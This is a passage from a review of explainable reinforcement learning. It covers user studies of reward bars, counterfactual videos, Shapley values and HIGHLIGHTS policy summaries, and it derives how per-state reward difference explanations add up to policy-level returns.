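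The table also makes the 2020 result for the original model look less certain. That model did significantly better than no explanation only in the fighting scenario (p = .019), the one closest to the earlier study. Even this result came from a test that treats one person's four answers as if they came from four people, and a second test gave p = .056. However, the differences were all in the expected direction, and four questions per scenario are less likely to detect a real difference than eight.

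The researchers leave open why distal explanations helped so much in the shared task. One likely reason is that helping someone requires knowing what they are about to do, and a distal explanation includes that action. For example, the delivery robot's colleague could hold the lift for it if told that it turned left to take the lift, but wouldn't know to do so if told only that it turned left to make more deliveries.

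### Showing what the other action leads to

Reward bars do not show what would happen after each action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a program that shows these outcomes in a video. COViz forces the agent to take its second-best action, lets it follow its policy for several more steps, and plays the result alongside what the agent really did.

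The researchers tested it on simulated cars on a highway. Each car earned rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-most lane, and the sizes of these rewards differed between the three cars they trained. Participants saw four situations for each car, then answered questions about which of two rewards the car prioritized.

In the first study, 115 crowd workers each saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw all three types, each with a different car. The table shows the average share of correct answers:

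| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Clips without explanations | 31% | not tested |
| COViz video | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Video and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, people did significantly better with the video and the bars together than with either alone, and there was no significant difference between the video and the bars. The second study always showed the combination last, so practice may have helped there, but the first study did not have this problem.

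People with reward bars scored surprisingly low, slightly below the 50% that guessing would give if each question had only two possible answers. The researchers nevertheless describe this performance as better than random. The bars could well have misled people, because they show the car's expected total reward rather than the reward it earns each time.

One of the cars earned 8 for each lane change and 5 for each step in the right-most lane. Suppose its predicted future includes two lane changes and ten steps in the right-most lane. Without discounting, the bars would be 16 and 50, and a reader would conclude that the car prioritizes the right-most lane. But the question was about the reward function, which gives more for changing lanes. The video helps because people can see roughly how often each event happens.

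There is also a simpler explanation for the combination's success. According to the researchers, the chart showed only the chosen action's components when it appeared alone, but both actions' components when it appeared with the video. The improvement might therefore come partly from being able to compare the bars, which is the purpose of a reward difference explanation. Testing a group that saw both sets of bars without the video would have shown whether it did. The researchers also based their agents on the hybrid reward architecture, so if they used its usual update rule, the bars may not have described the cars' actual policies.

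Two differences between the studies may explain why this result appears to contradict the finding that people with both reward bars and saliency maps were overwhelmed. The highway participants could go back to the explanations while they answered, whereas the tank-game participants had to predict each action before seeing its explanation. The video and the bars in the highway study were also both about what the car would gain. More information may do less harm when people can consult it at their own pace and all of it is relevant to the question.

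### The cost of a contrast

Contrastive explanations resemble how people explain things to each other. A contrast can make an explanation shorter, but the reader also has to keep the alternative in mind. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested whether the benefit of a shorter explanation outweighs this extra effort.

In one study, participants predicted how an agent would move in a maze, using a decision tree that described its whole policy. In the "complete" version, every branch of the tree ended in an action. In the contrastive version, some branches ended in an instruction to do the same as Alice, an imaginary player whose simple rule the participants had memorised. The researchers tested every combination of small trees, with 4 or 5 leaves, and large ones, with 9 or 10.

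Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions, but people answered faster with the complete tree when both trees were large and when only the contrastive tree was large. Speed did not differ significantly when the contrastive tree was the smaller one. The contrastive version was never significantly better on any measure, even though nearly everyone remembered Alice's rule.

This is a reason not to assume that an explanation will help just because it resembles the way people talk, but it is weak evidence about reward difference explanations (RDXs). The trees described what the agent would do without giving reasons, and they contrasted two whole policies. An RDX contrasts two actions in one state and can show both on the screen, so the reader has nothing to memorise.

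### Testing explanation methods against each other

Most studies compare a new explanation with no explanation or with a simple alternative. Singh and colleagues, for example, compared 37 people who received explanations from their reverse world model with 33 who received none. This kind of comparison can show that an explanation is better than none, but not whether another method would have worked better.

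Alabdulkarim and colleagues compared their influence-based explanations with heat maps, plain Q-values and no explanation. People who read the influence-based explanations predicted the agent's path best. They did significantly better than people without explanations, but not significantly better than the other two groups. They also rated their explanations as easier to understand, at 4.38 on average, compared with 3.28 for Q-values and 3.0 for heat maps. However, even readers who find an explanation easy to understand cannot tell from it when a route described as safer was no safer for that agent.

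In the largest recent comparison, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people an explanation of one decision and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing, so guessing would give 25%. Each person answered four questions for each of four types of explanation.

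| Explanation | Correct goal | Rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Summary of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People did clearly better than guessing for every goal only when they saw the video. With the reward summary, which comes from temporal reward decomposition, they did well only for the agent that was trying to lose a life. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognize it from the sign alone.

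Saliency maps did worst. For every goal, the most common answer was wrong. People most often mistook the agent whose goal was to survive for one whose goal was to eat energy pills and ghosts, perhaps because both goals require tracking the ghosts closely. This supports the objection that people's readings of saliency maps are highly subjective.

The video's success is weaker evidence in its favor than it seems. Anyone who watches an agent chase ghosts can infer that its goal is to eat them, but the video doesn't explain why the agent chose one action over another. Even with the video, people were wrong almost half the time. The description of the next action could hardly have revealed a long-term goal, so its low score is unsurprising.

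People also need explanations of more than one decision when several agents work together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports that people made better predictions about a search-and-rescue team when explanations included how the agents' tasks depended on each other. The other explanations described each agent's behaviour separately, so people had to work out the team's plan themselves.

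### Prediction, satisfaction and trust

These studies measure different things as understanding. Most often, they test whether people can predict the agent's next action, because the answer is easy to check. But people can predict an action correctly without knowing the reason for it. Someone who has watched the delivery robot turn left ten times can predict that it will turn left again without knowing whether it is avoiding collisions or accepting more of them to make more deliveries. Someone else may know that the robot weighs collisions against deliveries but be unable to work out which it will favor at the next fork.

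In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) also point out that an agent may take hundreds of actions to reach a goal, so predicting one of them may reveal little about its larger plan. They recommend asking about goals as well, or about what would have to change for the agent to act differently.

Asking people what an agent would do if its situation changed seems the best test of a single-action explanation, because the answer depends on why the agent acted. If people understand that a robot turned left to avoid a crowd, they should expect it to turn right when the crowd is gone. Researchers can then check that prediction by running the robot without the crowd.

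Every test also excludes explanations that would give away the answer. If participants must predict the agent's next action, the explanation cannot name it. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, a reward bar labelled "dots" would have revealed the goal. A method's score therefore depends partly on how much of the answer the researchers let its explanations include.

Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for any of these tests. In Amitai and colleagues' first study, the people who received no explanations were the least accurate but gave the highest average satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 7, though the differences in satisfaction were not significant. In the second study, 53% ranked the combination of video and reward bars last, although they answered most accurately with it. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, the reward summary came second in accuracy but last in every rating. StarCraft II players' ratings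 agreed better with their scores, since distal explanations improved both in the shared task. But in Madumal and colleagues' earlier study, the action influence model beat relevant variables on three of four quality ratings, but not on whether people felt they understood.

People's confidence is just as unreliable. After reading a description of the next action, participants in Towers and colleagues' study were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, but only about 28% of those answers were correct. An engineer who confidently misreads an explanation might be worse off than one who knows they have no explanation.

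Trust needs to be considered separately because more trust is not always better. Madumal and colleagues found no significant effect of their explanations on trust. They suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that the agent was not a trustworthy player. If the agent was untrustworthy, an explanation that increased trust would have done harm. A better experiment would include a good agent and a bad one, and test whether explanations help people trust the good one more and the bad one less.

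*XRL-Bench* (2024), a collection of automatic tests for explanations, warns that relying too much on human judgement can favour persuasive explanations over transparent ones. Studies could guard against this by giving one group false explanations, such as reward bars from a different agent. If that group were as satisfied as the group given true explanations, the ratings would be worthless as evidence of understanding. If it also predicted the agent's actions equally well, the truth of the explanations would not have improved predictions. The main studies of reward bars and action influence models had no such group. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study that comes closer by having participants predict an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation, and mark any explanation that seems made up.

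### The people, the games and the missing comparison

Most of the participants were crowd workers who spent less than an hour with an agent in which they had no stake. The researchers also excluded many of them. Narayanan and colleagues, for example, dropped 36 of 87 people for failing practice questions and acknowledge that their results may not apply to everyone. Engineers who need to fix an agent have more training and more time. The evidence that reward decomposition helps engineers still comes mainly from case studies in which researchers inspected their own agents, such as the Lunar Lander agent with its dominant shaping rewards.

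The games were also much simpler than most systems people would want explained. Anderson and colleagues designed their game so that everyone faced the same decisions, with only four possible targets, and they warn that the results might not hold in a full strategy game. With dozens of actions and reward types, people would have to choose which comparison to look at, and information overload would probably be worse.

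The results also depend on which decisions are explained. The highway study mainly used situations in which the two courses of action ended in states of very different value. When Amitai and colleagues instead picked situations by how often they occurred, people did worse than chance on the less informative situations unless they had both the video and the reward bars. Explanations of carefully chosen decisions may therefore look more helpful than explanations of whichever decision a user asks about.

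No published study appears to have compared reward decomposition directly with action influence models. Amitai and colleagues left causal explanations out of their comparison because these usually need additional information, such as a causal graph. Results from separate studies can't be used to compare the two methods, because the studies used different games, questions and scoring. For example, an average score of 10.90 out of 16 in StarCraft II can't be compared with results from the highway environment.

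A fair comparison of reward bars and causal chains would need one agent with both named rewards and a causal graph, and more than one kind of question. Reward bars should be better for questions about what the agent would give up, and causal chains for questions about what an action makes possible, so asking only one kind of question would largely determine which explanation did better.

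## Can explanations of single actions be added up to describe a whole policy?

The participants in most of these studies saw explanations of a handful of decisions, but someone who has to approve an agent usually wants a global explanation, one that covers the whole policy. In principle, the local explanations already contain one. If an agent always picks the action with the highest total, a complete list of its component Q-values determines what it does in every state and which rewards favour each choice. But that list has to cover every action in every state, so people need something shorter, and the obvious way to shorten it is to take averages.

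### Averages over starting states

Some averages are exact. Take the component Q-values of the agent's chosen action in each state where an episode can start, and average them over those states. The result is the reward of each type that the whole policy earns per episode, and these amounts add up to its total return $J$:

$$J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[Q_c^{\pi}(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big],\qquad \sum_c J_c(\pi)=J(\pi)$$

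Suppose half of the delivery robot's trips start at the fork in the first story, where turning left is worth 14 for deliveries and −2 for collisions. The other half start at the fork in the second story, where turning left is worth 12 for deliveries and 0 for collisions. The policy then averages 13 from deliveries and −1 from collisions per trip.

Averaging over every state on the trip would count later rewards more than once. If the robot bumps into someone in its first step (−10) and makes a delivery in its third (+20), the delivery counts as a future reward at all three steps, but the collision counts only at the first. Without discounting, the average is 20 for the delivery and −3.3 for the collision, so the collision penalty appears to be a third of its actual size.

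### The difference from another policy

These totals describe what the agent earns, but not what it gave up by acting as it did. A reward difference explanation (RDX) compares two actions, so its global counterpart should compare two policies. Let ρ be a reference policy, such as the previous version of the agent or a hospital's written procedure. In each state, the RDX between the agent's action and the reference's action is

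$$\Delta_c(s)=Q_c^{\pi}(s,\pi(s))-Q_c^{\pi}(s,\rho(s))$$

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved what is now called the performance difference lemma, which connects such one-step comparisons to the difference in return between two policies. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, proves it step by step for ordinary Q-values. Both state it for the total reward. The version below for reward components is derived using the same argument.

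Write $V_c^{\pi}(s)$ for $Q_c^{\pi}(s,\pi(s))$, and let the reference policy choose the actions from $s_0$ onwards. Add $\gamma V_c^{\pi}(s_{t+1})-V_c^{\pi}(s_t)$ to the reward at each step. In the discounted sum, these extra terms cancel between neighbouring steps and leave only $-V_c^{\pi}(s_0)$, so

$$V_c^{\rho}(s_0)-V_c^{\pi}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\big(r_{c,t}+\gamma V_c^{\pi}(s_{t+1})-V_c^{\pi}(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

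The first two terms in the inner brackets are the value of taking the reference's action once and following the agent's policy afterwards. Their expected value is $Q_c^{\pi}(s_t,\rho(s_t))$. The third term is the value of the agent's own action, so the brackets contain the RDX with its sign reversed:

$$V_c^{\rho}(s_0)-V_c^{\pi}(s_0)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\Delta_c(s_t)\Big]$$

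Now reverse the sign on both sides and average over the starting states. Let $d^{\rho}(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s)$ be the share of the reference policy's discounted visits that go to state $s$. Then

$$J_c(\pi)-J_c(\rho)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\rho}}\big[\Delta_c(s)\big]$$

The average RDX, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), is exactly the difference between the two policies' returns for that type of reward.

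This needs the exact component Q-values of a deterministic policy. Components learned by HRA's rule don't qualify, because each describes a different policy. Even small errors can matter. When γ = 0.99, the factor is 100, so if each component Q-value is off by up to 0.1, each RDX entry can be off by 0.2 and the difference in return by 20.

### Whose visits to count

The average is taken over the states that the *reference* policy visits. Suppose a trip has two steps and no discounting. The robot turns left at the fork, which brings 12 for deliveries and −2 for collisions whatever it does next. If it were in the right-hand corridor, it would take the lift, which brings 8 for deliveries and 0 for collisions. The reference policy turns right and takes the ramp, which brings 5 and 0.

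| | Deliveries | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| RDX at the fork (left − right) | +4 | −2 |
| RDX in the right-hand corridor (lift − ramp) | +3 | 0 |
| Sum over the reference policy's visits | +7 | −2 |
| Actual difference in return | 12 − 5 = +7 | −2 − 0 = −2 |

The robot never enters the right-hand corridor, so a log of its own trips would contain only the first row. Adding up the RDXs in that log gives +4 for deliveries, which is too low.

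The +4 does describe the effect of a small change in policy. Kakade and Langford consider an agent that follows another policy with a small probability α and its own policy otherwise. They show that as α rises from zero, the return at first changes in proportion to the average advantage of the other policy's actions over the states that the *agent* visits. If the robot followed the reference in 1% of its decisions, it would lose about 0.04 points for deliveries and save 0.02 for collisions. If it switched completely, it would lose 7 points for deliveries rather than 4, because the reference visits different states. Kakade and Langford call this difference in visited states a "measure mismatch".

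Averaging over the agent's own visits also gives the exact difference, but only with the component Q-values of the reference policy instead of the agent's. Those Q-values would have to be learned separately, and the bars would no longer show the values the agent used to choose its actions.

The identity helps find the decisions that produce the difference in return. To measure only the difference itself, one can run both policies and count the rewards of each type. In the table, 3 of the 7 points come from a corridor that the agent avoids. The agent's learned values may be inaccurate in places it avoids because it has little experience of them.

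In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, Lee (2022) altered states in the Atari game Amidar and found that deep Q-networks failed to generalise to them. He concludes that explanations based only on an agent's value and policy networks are unlikely to work, because these networks were not designed for reasoning about alternatives.

Lee's own method also compares the agent with a baseline policy, but it picks out individual decision points. For each candidate state, it splits the agent's return into the reward collected before and after reaching that state. It then computes the reward the agent would collect if it switched to the baseline there. The method treats the states where switching makes the most difference as the important ones. Because the comparison continues with the baseline after the switch, it can reveal a difference that builds up over many small decisions.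 An RDX instead changes one action and then returns to the agent's policy. Lee demonstrated his method on a grid world and on blackjack.

### What an average hides

Suppose an agent meets two kinds of state equally often. In the first kind, its RDX for safety and speed is (+6, −4), and in the second it is (−4, +6). The delivery robot might slow down in crowded corridors and hurry through empty ones, while the reference policy drives at a medium speed everywhere. The average is

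$$\tfrac12(+6,-4)+\tfrac12(-4,+6)=(+1,+1)$$

In every state, the robot gives up 4 points of either safety or speed to gain 6 of the other, but the average makes its actions look slightly safer and slightly faster. An agent with an RDX of (+1, +1) in every state would have the same average without ever facing a trade-off.

The average describes the robot's results correctly. If states occur as often as they do under the reference policy, the robot earns more than the reference for both safety and speed. But the average is misleading as a description of the robot's decisions.

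The minimal sufficient explanation in each state has one advantage and one disadvantage, but the one for the average is empty because no disadvantage is left to outweigh. Shortening the explanations and then combining them therefore gives a different result from averaging first and then shortening.

Reporting gains and losses separately helps a little. Safety gains 6 in half the states and loses 4 in the other half, so over all states its average gain is 3 and its average loss is 2. The same is true of speed. A reader can tell that the robot trades safety against speed, but not that the direction of the trade-off depends on the crowd.

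The average also depends on how often each kind of state occurs. If 90% of the corridors are crowded, the average is (+5, −3), and the robot seems to put safety first. If only 10% are crowded, the average is (−3, +5), and the same robot seems reckless. A hospital that reads an average computed in another hospital could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the robot, even though the policy is the same in both.

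Averaging RDXs can also hide rare states in which one consideration matters enormously. Suppose that in 999 of 1,000 decisions the RDX is 0 for safety and +2 for speed. In the remaining one, someone steps out in front of the robot, and braking has an RDX of +500 for safety and −10 for speed. The averages are +0.5 for safety and about +2 for speed, so speed appears to matter about four times as much as safety.

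Kakade and Langford describe a similar difficulty in learning. In one of their examples, an agent with two states improves its behaviour in the first and so visits the second less often. The second state's share of visits falls from 20% to as little as one in ten million, and progress stalls because the agent has too little experience there. They recommend starting the agent from a more even spread of states. An explanation could also average over an even spread, but that average would no longer describe the reward the agent receives in normal use.

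### Measuring the influence of each reward

MacGlashan and colleagues designed a measure that avoids the cancelling of positive and negative differences. It concerns agents with continuous actions, such as the force at each joint of a robot. The *influence* of a reward component in a state is meant to be the distance by which the best action would move if that component were absent. Computing this exactly would require training a new agent for every component, so the researchers look at a single small improvement step instead:

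$$I_i(s)=\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{a}Q(s,\bar a)-\nabla_{a}Q_{\neg i}(s,\bar a)\big\|$$

Here $\bar a$ is the agent's action, λ is the size of the step, and $Q_{\neg i}$ is the total without component $i$. The gradient $\nabla_a$ gives the direction of change in the action that would raise the value fastest. The *fractional influence* is each influence divided by the sum of all of them.

A component can have a large value but little influence. If the robot expects 50 points for deliveries at every speed, deliveries don't affect its choice of speed. An RDX would show this too.

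Since $Q$ and $Q_{\neg i}$ differ only by component $i$, the formula reduces to the steepness of that component at the chosen action. Suppose the robot is choosing its speed, and a slight increase would change the value at a rate of +4 per unit of speed for deliveries, −3 for collisions and −1 for battery use. The fractional influences are then 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%.

The slopes in this example add up to zero, as they must at the peak of the total unless the action is at the limit of its range. No component can then have more than half of the fractional influence. If safety and speed were the only components, each would get exactly 50% at such a peak in every state, whichever one the designer had weighted more heavily. The measure is more informative when there are many components, or when the agent is still learning and has not reached the peak.

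MacGlashan and colleagues plotted fractional influence over one run of a harder version of BipedalWalker, in which a two-legged robot has to get past obstacles. The reward for moving forward dominated the penalty for falling except at two points, when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when it got stuck. The researchers infer that the stuck robot preferred standing to falling. An average over the run would have shown mainly the forward reward and mostly hidden these two moments.

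They also averaged influence over 10 training runs of Lunar Lander. The crash penalty's influence was large early on and then declined, while the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed stayed influential throughout. Juozapaitis and colleagues had noticed that shaping rewards dominated the individual decisions they inspected. The averages suggest that this pattern extended beyond those decisions, although the two groups trained different kinds of agents.

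The best evidence for the measure comes from a change the researchers made to training. Early in training, the walking robot often stood still, and the penalty for falling had much more influence on average than the reward for moving forward. The researchers suspected that the penalty was discouraging exploration. They reduced its initial weight to 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1 during training, and the robot made significantly more progress early on.

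However, influence has no sign. In the example with the crowded and empty corridors, averaging the absolute differences gives 5 for both safety and speed. This correctly shows that both matter, but not which one the agent sacrifices in each corridor.

### Grouping states before averaging

Averaging over similar states loses less information. In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) group states automatically and connect the groups in an *abstract policy graph*. Each node is a group of states in which the agent takes the same action and has a similar expected future. Each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another when the agent follows its policy.

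The program first groups recorded states by the agent's action. Within each group, it then measures how much the average value of a state depends on each yes-or-no feature $f$:

$$I_f=\big(q_{f0}-q_{f1}\big)\sqrt{p_{f0}\,p_{f1}}$$

Here $q_{f0}$ and $q_{f1}$ are the average state values without and with the feature, and $p_{f0}$ and $p_{f1}$ are the shares of such states in the group. The program splits the group along the feature with the largest absolute value of this number, repeating until no feature in any group exceeds a threshold. It then counts the recorded transitions between groups. The splits also provide local explanations, because they show which features would move a given state into another group.

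The researchers tested this in PrereqWorld, an artificial manufacturing task in which making one item may require others. Given 10% of the non-terminal states, the program correctly classified features as important or unimportant over 93% of the time, and its accuracy rose to 98.7% with 80% of the states. The graphs also stayed small, with the number of nodes growing more slowly than the number of items as the number of states rose from 32 to more than a billion.

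The graph can also predict actions several steps ahead. Its predictions were consistently correct when the task involved no chance, but in random versions they became steadily less accurate the further ahead they went. This is partly because the arrows are also averages. If half the states in a node always lead to the ward and the other half always lead to the charging dock, the graph shows a 50% chance of each for every state in the node. Topin and Veloso had begun a user study but reported no results from it.

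Grouping by state value can merge states that a reward decomposition would keep apart. At both of the delivery robot's forks, it turns left and expects a total of 12. The program would not separate them, although the robot accepts a risk of collision at one and avoids it at the other. Topin and Veloso point out that their procedure also works with other measures of similarity. Splitting on the component values would separate the forks, since these are 14 and −2 at one and 12 and 0 at the other. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

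The importance formula can also miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose a state has a value of 10 when two features are both present or both absent, and 0 otherwise, with all four combinations equally common. The average value is 5 whether a given feature is present or absent, so both features have an importance of zero and the program leaves states with values of 10 and 0 in the same group.

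### Shapley values

Another approach divides credit among the features of the state. It uses the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games and divides a group's payoff fairly among its players. Each player's share is the average amount it adds when the players join in every possible order:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\big(v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big)$$

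where $F$ is the set of players and $v(C)$ is the payoff of group $C$.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) treats the state's features as the players and the probability of an action as the payoff. If the agent sees only some of the features, the payoff is the action's average probability over all the states the agent visits in which those features have the same values as in the state being explained. The features' Shapley values then add up to the difference between the action's probability in that state and its average probability over all the states the agent visits.

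Their example is a self-driving car that passes two junctions. The first sign shows an arrow to the right and a distance of 10 miles, and the car turns right. The second shows an arrow to the left and a distance of 2 miles, and the car turns left. Without the signs, the probability of a right turn is one half. At the first junction, either the arrow or the distance alone raises it to 1, so each receives a Shapley value of +0.25 for turning right. At the second junction, each receives −0.25.

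The distance gets half the credit even if the car follows only the arrows. Beechey and colleagues discuss an alternative that fills in the missing features independently and would give an unused feature no credit. But it can create states that never occur, such as a right arrow with 2 miles, and the agent's response to those may be meaningless.

Each feature's Shapley values average to zero over the two junctions. This happens in every task if the average is taken over the same visits used to compute the values. Across those visits, the average probability of turning right is the same whichever features the agent sees, so on average no feature changes it. The sum is therefore correct but contains no information about the policy.

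Researchers who explain classifiers can keep a feature's local values from cancelling out by dividing up the model's *error* among the features. Beechey and colleagues describe a method by Covert and others that measures how much each feature reduces the expected error. Because Shapley values are linear, the global value is exactly the average of the local ones, so a feature that helps everywhere gets a large score.

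Beechey and colleagues also use Shapley values to explain the agent's return, which can give a very different result. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes, so the arrow determines what the car does but contributes nothing to its return. To compute these values, they hide features in one state and let the agent see everything in the others. Adding up the values over states can therefore miss the combined effect of hiding features in several states. If a car could correct a wrong turn at the next junction, hiding either sign alone might not reduce its return, but hiding both might leave it lost.

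The number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature, so 20 features have more than a million combinations. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) say the computation this requires is an obstacle to using the method, and they present a faster approximation, FastSVERL.

*ReShap* (2026) uses Shapley values to build a simpler policy, either a decision tree or a linear or logistic model, that imitates the trained one. This combines local explanations better than adding them up, because a tree can branch on whether the corridor is crowded and choose a different action in each case. The simpler policy also produces an action for every state, so anyone can run it beside the agent and count how often their actions differ. But a tree that matches the agent's actions may still do so for different reasons, as with the tree in *Distal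 Explanations*.

Many works build an interpretable substitute that imitates a trained policy. Saulières lists 34, of which half use decision trees and nine use graphs.

### Is an action influence graph already global?

An action influence graph covers every action and applies in every state, so there may seem to be no need to add up explanations of single actions. In the reduced StarCraft II game, each of the four actions has its own set of causal chains, and combining these sets reproduces the graph that the researchers drew before training.

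This makes the graph a global description of the environment rather than of the policy. A description of the policy would also have to show when the agent builds barracks and how often it goes on to attack.

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) separates these two parts. Its graphs combine the probability that the agent takes each action in a state with the probability that the action leads to each next state. An action influence model has a counterpart to the second probability but not to the first.

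The decision tree that Madumal and colleagues later added fills part of this gap by showing when the agent chooses each action. For StarCraft II, the small tree and the causal graph together nearly give a readable account of the whole policy. But the few actions that the tree mispredicts may include the rare, decisive ones, and neither the tree nor the graph shows how often the agent follows a causal chain to its end.

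## Do selected and explained decisions show people an agent's overall strategy?

A policy summary shows a few of an agent's decisions in detail, whereas an average covers every decision but loses the details. The summary usually consists of short video clips of the agent at work, and viewers have to infer the general strategy from them. What they learn therefore depends heavily on which decisions the program picks.

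### Picking the decisions that matter most

Anyone can watch a recording of an agent, but most of it will be dull. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. Their program, also called HIGHLIGHTS, looks for states in which the choice of action makes a big difference. It measures the importance of a state by the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions:

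$$I(s)=\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

A turn in a city is not very important if taking the next one gets the car to its destination almost as quickly. A highway exit is more important because missing it can cause a long delay.

The program runs the trained agent in simulation and keeps a fixed number of states as a summary. Once the summary is full, a new state replaces the least important one if it is more important. Since a single state is hard to interpret, the program saves the steps around it as a clip. In the researchers' experiments, a summary had five 40-step clips from 50 simulated games.

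The most important states are often very similar, so a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, adds a rule to keep the summary diverse. It compares a new state only with the most similar state already in the summary, and replaces that state if the new one is more important.

Suppose the delivery robot has three possible actions and its summary has room for two clips. It meets four states in this order:

| State | Best Q-value | Second-best | Worst | Best − worst | Best − second-best |
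|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steps out in front of it | 10 | 8 | −40 | 50 | 2 |
| The lift doors are closing | 14 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| The corridor forks | 12 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Someone else steps out | 11 | 9 | −37 | 48 | 2 |

HIGHLIGHTS fills the summary with the first two states, a near-collision and the lift. It skips the fork, because the fork's score of 3 is lower than the lift's 10. The last state scores 48, so it replaces the lift, and the summary ends up with two near-collisions. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the last state only with the first near-collision, which scores 50, so it skips the last state and keeps the lift.

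The final column of the table shows the importance measure from *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021), which compares the Q-value of the best action with that of the second-best action instead of the worst. The paper's version of Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, some of which overlap, such as "left" and "up-left". Two of the three agents largely ignored certain actions, so the Q-values of those actions could be arbitrarily low and the gap between the best and worst actions meant little.

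The choice of measure can completely change the summary. The second-best measure ranks the lift as the robot's most important state, and it ranks a near-collision no higher than the fork because the robot has two good ways to avoid the person. An owner worried about collisions would prefer the original measure. The second-best measure also fails if the two best actions are interchangeable and the agent has learned the same value for both, because the gap between them is then zero even if every other action is disastrous.

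### Choosing the better player

Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents' average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Forty crowd workers watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose which one should play for them.

People chose the better agent significantly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, and far more often than with clips from the start of play. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best agent took more risks early. Watching an agent from the start for as long as time allows can therefore be a poor way to judge it.

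In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made the odds of a correct choice about four times as high as the original version did in the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents. Participants often mentioned that the summary showed the weakest agent being caught by a ghost.

People's confidence did not reliably reflect how well they chose. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it omits.

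### What the importance measure misses

An average can hide a rare emergency, while HIGHLIGHTS puts it first but doesn't show how rare it is. Someone who sees two near-collisions can't tell whether the robot has one every hour or every year. Amir and Amir recommend that summaries also show how likely each state is.

A more serious problem is that the program relies on the agent's own Q-values. If the robot has never learned that hitting people is bad, its Q-values for braking and driving on will be almost equal. The state's importance will then be near zero, and the summary will omit the decision the robot's owner most needs to see. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may not recognise important states, and suggest combining the importance values of several agents.

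The measure can also miss trade-offs, because it uses total Q-values. Suppose the robot has only two options at a fork, and turning left is better by 30 for deliveries but worse by 29 for collisions. The importance of this state is only 1, even though turning left is much more dangerous. A program could catch such decisions if it ranked states by their largest component difference instead of the difference in total Q-values.

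### Adding saliency maps

A summary of clips shows what the agent did but not why, so Huber and colleagues added saliency maps to the clips as green highlights. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One was trained on the normal score, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost ate it.

The study had 133 crowd workers in four groups. Two groups saw random clips and two saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, and one group of each kind also saw saliency maps. Participants named the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy and described the strategy in words. They then chose the better player from each pair of agents. The table shows the average results:

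| Clips | Score for naming objects | Better player chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random, with maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with maps | 2.55 | 71% |

People named the objects significantly better with clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, both without maps (p = .008) and with them (p < .001). They also chose the better player more often with these clips, but this difference was significant only without maps (p = .014).

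Adding maps did not significantly improve results in any of these comparisons. People who saw random clips chose the better player somewhat more often with maps (p = .062), which was the result closest to significance. Written descriptions of the agents' strategies also seemed slightly better when HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips had maps (p = .088), and they more often mentioned that the agents paid attention mainly to the area around Pac-Man.

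Huber and colleagues found that most participants did not mention the maps when they explained their answers. Moving highlights are hard to follow, and people may not know how to interpret them. In pilot tests, an agent that had not yet learned what was important spread its attention over the maze, and some people thought it was good because it seemed to consider more information.

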